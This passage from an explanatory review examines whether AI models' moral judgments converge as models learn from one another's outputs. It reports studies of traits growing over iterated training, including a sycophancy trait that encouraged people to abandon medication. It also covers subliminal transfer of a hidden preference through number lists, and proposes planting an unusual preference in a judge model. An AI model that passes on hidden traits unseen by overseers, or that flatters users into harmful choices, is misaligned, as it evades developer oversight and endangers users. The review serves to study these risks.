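| 10 | 3.1% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 163 |

Passing on more data slows the forgetting but does not stop it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which fine-tuned language models in such a chain, makes the same point about the 50,000 passages it used per generation. Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain can keep what it was taught if each generation trains slightly longer than the last.

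If each model adopts whichever habit seems more probable, instead of choosing at random, the chain exaggerates the prior. With ten verdicts per generation, about 84% of later models would have the lying habit, although every model started out giving it a probability of only 60%.

Language models may not have priors in this sense. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looks for the point at which passing a text along no longer changes it, without assuming that models have priors. This point is similar to the attractors that conversations between copies of a model drift towards.

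### Early evidence that biases grow

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They prove that if all learners share a prior and each picks the most probable hypothesis, a long enough chain settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. (In the example above, ten random verdicts always leave some chance of switching back, so the chain stops at 84%.) Of two reasonable views, the one with the slightly lower prior can therefore disappear. If filtering the data between generations rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among the rest.

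In their main experiment, a model looked at examples of which objects turned on a light, guessed the rule, and used it to write examples for the next copy. The model's weights did not change. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. Rules in which the screen did not turn on the light then became more common over successive generations, especially when the original examples gave little evidence about the rule. With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of only 4.8 of the 8 original examples, compared with 7.7 when an outside program checked every rule.

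Ren and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of preference training on Llama-2-7B, with another model judging which replies were more helpful. The replies kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which bias to look for.

A study of political bias came closer to moral judgment. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had GPT-2 continue passages from these articles and trained it further on its own continuations, for ten generations. They used a classifier to label each text by the kind of outlet it resembled. GPT-2's text leaned right despite the balanced articles, and the lean grew over the generations.

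A simulation in the same paper shows how balanced data can produce this result. The researchers drew 10,000 numbers from a symmetric distribution with a mean of 0.5, but weighted them by an earlier estimate with a mean of 0.6. When they repeated this with numbers drawn from each new estimate, the estimates moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. Without the weighting, they stayed where they were. The earlier estimate acted like a prior that even a large sample did not cancel.

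The first version of the paper reported that two remedies curbed both the bias and model collapse. But in the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that the bias kept growing even when collapse was under control. A developer who monitored only text quality could therefore miss the bias. Its direction probably depends on the model, since the paper cites other studies that found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT and Gemini.

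### Seven seeded traits

These results suggested that almost any bias would grow once it entered a training loop. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models and more traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

They first gave a model one of seven traits by fine-tuning it on a small set of machine-written examples:

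- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- luck, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice
- pessimism about the stock of the chip maker Nvidia

Starting with the resulting seed model, each model wrote the training data for the next. The researchers compared three training methods.

| Method | What each new model learns from | Where each round starts |
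|---|---|---|
| Chat training | The previous model's answers to people who want advice | The initial model, before it had the trait |
| Document training | Free-form texts by the previous model | The initial model |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs in which the previous model's answer is preferred to the initial model's | The previous model, or in a variant the initial one |

GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. They chose this threshold so that random variation in GPT-4o-mini's ratings would rarely count as amplification.

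In chat training, most traits stayed level or faded, and the exceptions depended on small details. For example, the luck trait grew when the seed model had learned it from 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data made traits persist, in some runs for 20 rounds, but did not make them grow.

The researchers tested document training on three of the traits with four Qwen and Llama models. A trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. In the clearest cases of amplification, each model had learned from only 30 documents, and with 50 documents, the trait stayed level or faded.

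They also reran cases of chat training in which a trait had grown. When they kept the original seed model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew in 43 of 170 reruns. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in one of 170. The second result may make growth look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait, leaving nothing to amplify. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns.

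Preference training gave a different result. When weights carried over between rounds, the bliss and luck traits grew strongly across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the initial model, traits mostly did not grow.

### Why restarting helps, and when it might not

Training a model to imitate its own answers should change it little, because it already writes that way. The preference pairs, however, reward whatever distinguishes the latest model from the initial one, so if the weights carry over, each round pushes the model further in the same direction.

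A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the difference. Let d be the distance between a model and the initial model in their log-odds of telling Dana to lie, and suppose one round of training adds k times that distance to the model it starts from. Then

with restarts: next d = k × d

with weights carried over: next d = (1 + k) × d

Suppose the initial model recommends lying 50% of the time and the seed model 60%. The table gives the share after five more rounds.

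| k | With restarts | With weights carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 96% |
| 1 | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 1.5 | 96% | over 99.99% |

If weights carry over, the leaning grows whenever training has any effect. With restarts, it grows only if k is above 1. In theory, preference training that runs to convergence has a k of 1/τ, where τ is the penalty for departing from the starting model. Roe and colleagues used penalties between 0.025 and 0.4, which would put k between 2.5 and 40. The restarts may therefore have prevented growth because training was brief, usually a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs. The one restarted setup in which a trait grew used much more data per round and a learning rate that never fell, which fits this explanation. But growth in that setup stopped after the second round, which the calculation does not predict.

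Roe and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on each other, but a developer who trains for longer should check that restarting still works. Restarting also discards anything useful the model learned in earlier rounds. It has shown a benefit only for preference training, since in document training no trait grew even when the researchers let weights carry over.

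This last result makes the GPT-2 study harder to explain, because GPT-2's weights also carried over, yet its bias grew. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word in the main test, which favors common content. Another is that GPT-2 is much weaker than the models Roe and colleagues used.

### When growth makes a model incoherent

Traits that grew in chat and document training usually damaged the model. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luck, but its answers were mostly lucky emojis. Models with growing hopelessness repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since developers would notice a broken model and users would abandon it.

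The protection is weaker in preference training. Sentences became much shorter, but the answers remained fairly coherent. In the runs where luck grew, the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, rose at first. The model's wording became less predictable even as its attitude became more extreme, so a developer who relied on variety of wording would have seen an improvement.

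Sycophancy is a worrying exception in chat training. In the runs where it grew, the models used formulaic praise but stayed fluent, and they encouraged people who planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. Moral leanings could also grow without being easy to notice, since a model that goes from telling Dana to lie in 60% of answers to 95% may write as well as before.

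### Why fading traits can also reduce diversity

Roe and colleagues treat the fading of traits as reassuring. It is reassuring for a trait like misalignment, but it may also reduce moral diversity. Suppose two developers start from the same initial model, which leans towards honesty, and one of them teaches it to give more weight to loyalty. If that change fades over later rounds, both developers end up with a model that leans towards honesty, and the difference between their models disappears even though no trait has grown.

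Iterated learning predicts this outcome because a seeded trait is a departure from the initial model's own behavior, and a chain that keeps restarting from that model should drift back towards it. The theory also predicts that more data will slow the drift, which fits the finding that traits lasted longer when each model learned from 250 or 1,000 answers. The experiments therefore contradict the theory less than their title suggests. They show that implanted traits seldom grow, but they did not track whether the initial model's own leanings became stronger, which is the subject of Ren and colleagues' theorem.

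### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even if a developer removes every text that expresses an unwanted trait, a model trained on the remaining data can still inherit it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows, in Roe and colleagues' summary, that beliefs can pass between models even when the training data never mentions them.

In the best-known example, a model that had been made to prefer owls wrote lists containing only numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, also developed a stronger preference for owls. The preference transferred when both models had started from the same weights, but generally did not otherwise. A model's output carries traces of its weights, so training a second model with the same starting weights to reproduce that output in one respect also makes it more like the first in others.

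If moral leanings transfer in this way, a model that favors lying for a friend could pass on that leaning through its answers to arithmetic problems, and filtering out moral content would not prevent it. The risk would be greatest within one developer's model family, where the student and the teacher often share a starting point. Restarting every round from the same initial model would not remove the risk, because the student and the teacher would still share that starting point. Models from different companies start from different weights, so leanings are more likely to spread between them through openly stated verdicts. The experiments covered a single transfer from teacher to student, so they do not show whether a hidden trait would grow, persist or fade over a chain of models.

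### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Models can also pass values to their successors without any training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then saved it or stopped. After every change, it left a message for the next version of itself. Stroganov gave the models no goal in some runs, asked them to make themselves happier in others, and asked for a better version in the rest. Each model did three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54.

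Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness narrowly missed this threshold, appearing in four of GPT-4o's nine runs. Repeated rewriting did not create the agreement, because all three values were already present in the first prompts that the models saved. The models also never saw each other's prompts. A more likely cause is that their developers had trained them for similar purposes.

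Differences between the models also survived. Stroganov compared which groups of value words appeared in the final prompts. The overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models, where 1 means identical. For each of the five models that could still be tested, the final prompts were closer to the values that model named when asked directly than to those any other model named. Iterated learning would predict this for a chain whose weights never change, since every version applies the same assumptions to the prompt it inherits.

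A stable list of values is weak evidence about behavior. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions of the prompt. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's changes and had it compare answers written under the old and new prompts, without knowing which was which. It could not reliably pick the better answer in any of the 20 cases, so the answers apparently did not change with the prompts.

The values are also too general to settle a dilemma. A typical Claude prompt included an instruction to be honest about uncertainty and the limits of the model's knowledge. A model can follow that instruction and still sincerely advise Dana to lie. All six models could list honesty among their values and still disagree about what Dana should do.

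### From seeded personas to contested views

Bliss and luck are poor stand-ins for moral positions. A judge can score how mystical an answer sounds, but advice to protect a friend differs from advice to tell the truth in more than degree. Most people would also see sycophancy or hopelessness in an adviser as a fault, whereas thoughtful people defend both loyalty and honesty. Because the initial model was trained on many arguments for each, a moral leaning may be easier to shift than an artificial persona, or harder to lose, and we can't determine which from these experiments.

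Roe and colleagues' experiments were also limited in scale, using at most about a thousand training examples per round and only Qwen and Llama models. Their prompts included personal dilemmas about work, health and everyday life, so the same method could easily test Dana's case. Researchers could seed one copy of a model with a preference for loyalty and another with a preference for honesty, then record how often each recommends lying after every round. If both copies returned to the initial model's answer, the repeated training would have erased the difference between them without amplifying either preference.

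It is harder to say what happens when models from different families learn from each other. Most work on iterated learning assumes that all learners share a prior, and in nearly all the experiments above a model learned only from its own predecessors. The earlier example can at least suggest an answer. Suppose one family's prior gives the lying habit a probability of 60%, another's gives it 20%, and the two take turns learning from each other. If each family learned only from its own models, they would end up at 60% and 20%. If each turn passes on one verdict, they settle at about 49% and 28%. If it passes on ten, they settle at about 39% and 38%. More data per turn makes the first teacher's influence last longer within a single family, but it can make two families that learn from each other nearly identical, even though each new model still starts with its own family's prior.

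## Whether released models' moral judgments are converging

In the experiments so far, researchers built the loops themselves and knew which model had learned from which. People who want advice use released models, and outsiders rarely know what those models learned from. Researchers can still check whether newer models' answers are more alike than older models' answers.

### Ratings of moral violations

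In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenes come from a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions rest on several separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each moral scene mainly violates one of these. In a care scene, a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes.

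Kirgis calculated each company's bias on each foundation:

bias = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

If people rate three loyalty scenes at 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5 and a model rates each scene half a point lower, its bias on loyalty is −0.5. A model that is too harsh on some scenes and equally lenient on others has a bias of zero, even though its ratings differ from people's.

Kirgis used principal component analysis to find the combinations of ratings on which the models differed most. The first combination, which separated the models best, mainly reflected loyalty. The second contrasted concern for sanctity with concern for fairness and liberty. Kirgis then plotted every model and the average American on these two axes.

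On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Kirgis suggests this gap arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, as it does for Dana, and developers train directly for honesty.

Models from the same company tended to be close together on the map, and at almost every company the larger and more capable models were further from the average American. Kirgis writes in the summary that differences between models also grow with capability, but the trend in the results is a growing distance from people, which can occur while models converge. Suppose people rate a loyalty scene at 2.0, two companies' older models rate it at 1.8 and 1.6, and their newer models rate it at 1.2 and 1.1. The newer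 models are further from people, but the gap between them is half as large.

The human point on the map is also an average, and many individual Americans may be further from it than any of the models. Kirgis averaged each model's answers too, so the study can't show how much one model's ratings vary.

In July 2026, The Economist tested 25 leading models with a different questionnaire, the World Values Survey, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Most of the models leaned towards self-expression rather than survival, but they were far apart from each other. Kirgis's study also found that models with the same leaning could hold different positions.

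How closely models' moral judgments match people's depends on the test. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that larger models were closer to human preferences, with the distance about 21% smaller for a tenfold increase in size. Models may also seem closer to people than they are when the questions are familiar. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then matched people's less well.

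### Choices in dilemmas

Two models can give different ratings and still make the same choice. Suppose one rates lying to the manager at 1 and betraying the friend at 2, while another rates them at 2 and 3. Their ratings differ by one point on each act, but both models would tell Dana to lie.

Chen and colleagues studied models' choices in the Reddit dilemmas described earlier. They sorted the values behind the options into four broad groups and averaged each group's win rates against the other three. Benevolence and connection, the group that includes loyalty in relationships, had the lowest average for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini, and was statistically significantly below every other group in each model (p < 0.001). All three models also gave more weight to security on a women's advice forum than on a career forum.

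The result fits the low ratings for loyalty in Kirgis's study, although loyalty to an employer differs from loyalty to a friend. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with people who faced the same choices. The most common conflict in the friendship forum was between security and connection. If many of those posts were about whether to stay close to someone who treated the writer badly, most people might choose security too.

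Models that prefer the same broad values can still disagree about particular cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of identical dilemmas, averaging 71%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because a few verdicts are much more common than others. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, ranged from 0.32 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so these models were far from interchangeable.

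An individual model's verdicts vary much less. The same study measured how much a model's verdict changed when the researchers repeated a question, on a scale from 0 for no variation to 1 for an even spread across all verdicts. DeepSeek, one of the less consistent models, averaged only 0.16. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that older models such as Llama-2-7B often assigned substantial probability to both sides of a dilemma, while newer and larger ones, such as GPT-5.1, usually put nearly all of it on one side. Most of the models leaned against breaking a rule.

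Released models therefore look more like groups that each give a consistent verdict than like models that all vary their verdicts in the same proportions. So Dana is more likely to get a different verdict by switching models than by asking the same model again.

Models' reasons may vary less than their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and found that models gave nearly the same kind of justification whatever the dilemma. Some models' justifications did not even fit the action they chose. If two models give Dana different verdicts but both talk about balancing honesty and compassion, that talk probably doesn't explain why they disagree.

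### Similar wording and similar ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found much stronger similarity in open-ended writing. They took 100 requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as for a metaphor about time, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and measured how similar the embeddings were. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

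Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a format and a tone. They measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest average similarities between models, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers collected by Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than the original comparison suggested.

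Embeddings partly reflect a text's subject, as the diversity score for the WildChat conversations does, so replies that give Dana opposite advice could still look very similar. The scores also mix content with style. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found that models' outputs are similar in meaning but differ in form, a difference that embedding similarity hides.

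*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem by asking 105 models for single words. Every model answered each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt, whereas 31% of people in an older survey named it first. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were US undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

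Virtues were the category closest to morality, and the answers were among the least concentrated. When Parikh asked for a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23% of answers. So models can agree almost completely about trees without agreeing about virtues, and findings about everyday words or metaphors may not carry over to Dana's case.

### Shared mistakes and shared standards

Two models agreeing on a correct answer is weak evidence that they are alike, so some researchers look only at questions that both models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did this for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and for 71 models on a different set of 14,042. Among the 349 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, the figures were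 60% and 33%.

Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because test writers choose wrong answers that look right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one that people might well choose too. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% right, while the best single model got 91%.

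According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, this correlation implies that averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by only 15%. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

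Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, studied a task that requires more judgment. They had 16 models rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade US math lessons on seven aspects of teaching quality, such as how well the teacher managed behavior and corrected students' errors. Trained experts had rated the same lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with the experts'. Each model's ratings of different aspects also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, as if the model were applying one general idea of good teaching.

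Hardy and Kim also knew how much each teacher's students had learned compared with what the students' earlier results predicted. When they used only the ratings that all the models in a group agreed on, the ratings often matched students' progress less closely. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the variation in error, so a school could not reliably fix the problem by switching models.

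However, the experts watched videos of the lessons, while the models read transcripts. The models may agree partly because they all miss the same things, such as a teacher's tone or a child who looks confused. Models that advise Dana also can't see the friend or the manager, so they may all rely on the same guesses about what those two people are like.

### Older and newer models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated models' preferences from many choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' preferences were more alike. Some of this increase could come from larger models answering more consistently. For example, if two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8 and half the variance in each model's measured preferences is noise, the measured correlation is 0.4. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the variance would raise the measured correlation to 0.72 without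 any change in the underlying preferences.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. One of its questions is which of two people, companies or countries a model trusts more. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical across models. Models might therefore agree more about whom to trust than about what someone in Dana's position should do.

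The one-word census is the newest comparison across model generations. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were in light of all the other models' answers. A score one bit lower means the other models give those answers about twice as often.

| Model line | Older model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
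| Claude, earlier releases | 2.29 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) |
| Claude, latest releases | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when several moved away from the common answers. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large only with large, the overall trend across six companies was weak and no longer statistically significant. Models therefore do not always converge, even when naming trees.

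There is less evidence of convergence in moral judgments. The clearest change seems to be that newer models are individually more decisive about each dilemma. It is still unclear whether models from different companies also reach the same verdicts more often. To find out, researchers would need to give the same dilemmas many times to successive models from several companies, then separate the variation within each model from the variation between models.

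### Four possible causes

Even clear convergence would not show that models had learned from each other. Their judgments could also be alike because the models were trained on the same web pages, with similar methods, or by companies with similar policies.

Good evidence suggests that models are already somewhat similar before companies train them to be assistants. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), base models, which have only learned to predict text, wrote varied metaphors about time when prompted plainly. When the prompt resembled a conversation with an assistant, they more often compared time to a river or a thief, much as finished models do. Parikh found that when base models ranked the most common answers in a category, they put the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and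 colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found that moral concepts already had a human-like structure after the first stage of training. Later training partly rearranged that structure.

Even if the similarity predates a model's own alignment training, it may come from other models rather than from human writing. A recent base model may have been trained on a lot of text written by earlier models, including conversations with chatbots, and could have learned from those conversations how an assistant talks.

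Later training also matters. On one measure, Parikh found that most of the shift towards other models' answers happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base version of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, never answered "serendipity" when asked to pick a word. After fine-tuning, this was its most common answer, as it is for models in general. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in one part of the data, a simulated random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This is a plausible example of a habit spreading through synthetic data, though Parikh's evidence is only correlational.

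Company policies could explain why Kirgis found models grouped by company, but so could each company's reuse of its own data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in the larger comparison, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, far more than the 13% expected by chance. The similarity therefore extends well beyond any one company, and shared web data, common training methods or learning across companies could each explain it equally well.

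Agreement on unusual answers is stronger evidence of copying than agreement on common ones. Most pairs of models in the smaller comparison agreed on about 60% of their shared mistakes, but one from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Common web data can hardly explain this, because other pairs share much of it too. Similarly, if two models suggested the same odd excuse for Dana's missed shift, that would be much stronger evidence of copying than if both advised Dana to be kind and honest.

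### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of another model's labels by training otherwise identical models with and without them. They would do this with two different base models, using the same pairs of replies to dilemmas for both. People would choose the better reply in one version of the experiment, and judging models would choose in the others. The people and judging models would follow the same written policy, and the number of labels and the training method would stay the same.

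Suppose A initially recommends lying to people in Dana's position 30% of the time and B 60%. The results might look like this:

| Who labels the replies | A recommends lying | B recommends lying | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| The same judging model for both | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| A different judging model for each | 80% | 45% | 35 |

These invented results would show that the shared judge made the models more alike, because the gap shrinks only slightly with human labels and grows with separate judges. If the gap also shrank with separate judges, the judges might already give similar labels, which researchers could check by having both label the same replies. If it shrank just as much with human labels, the policy or the training method would be a more likely cause. Repeating the experiment with a second policy and a second method would help tell those two apart.

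The human labels and the judging model's labels would also need to be equally consistent. Human labels are usually noisier, so researchers could add random errors to the judge's labels until the two matched. They should also train several copies in each condition, since chance differences between training runs can be large.

Testing the influence of web text requires training new base models, which is expensive but feasible at a small scale. Researchers could train one group of models on text published before ChatGPT's release in 2022, another on an equal amount of recent text, and a third on recent text with all detectable machine-written material removed. If the models trained on unfiltered recent text gave more similar verdicts than those in the other two groups, text from earlier models would be the most likely reason. If both groups trained on recent text gave equally similar verdicts,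 changes in what people write about might explain the similarity instead.

Planting an unusual preference in one judge model would make copying easier to trace. Researchers could train the judge to treat lies told over the phone as much worse than lies in writing, a distinction few people would draw so sharply. If models trained on its labels began advising users to text a lie rather than tell it by phone, they would almost certainly have learned this from the judge. The researchers could then use those models as judges for the next generation and measure whether the preference faded, persisted or grew.
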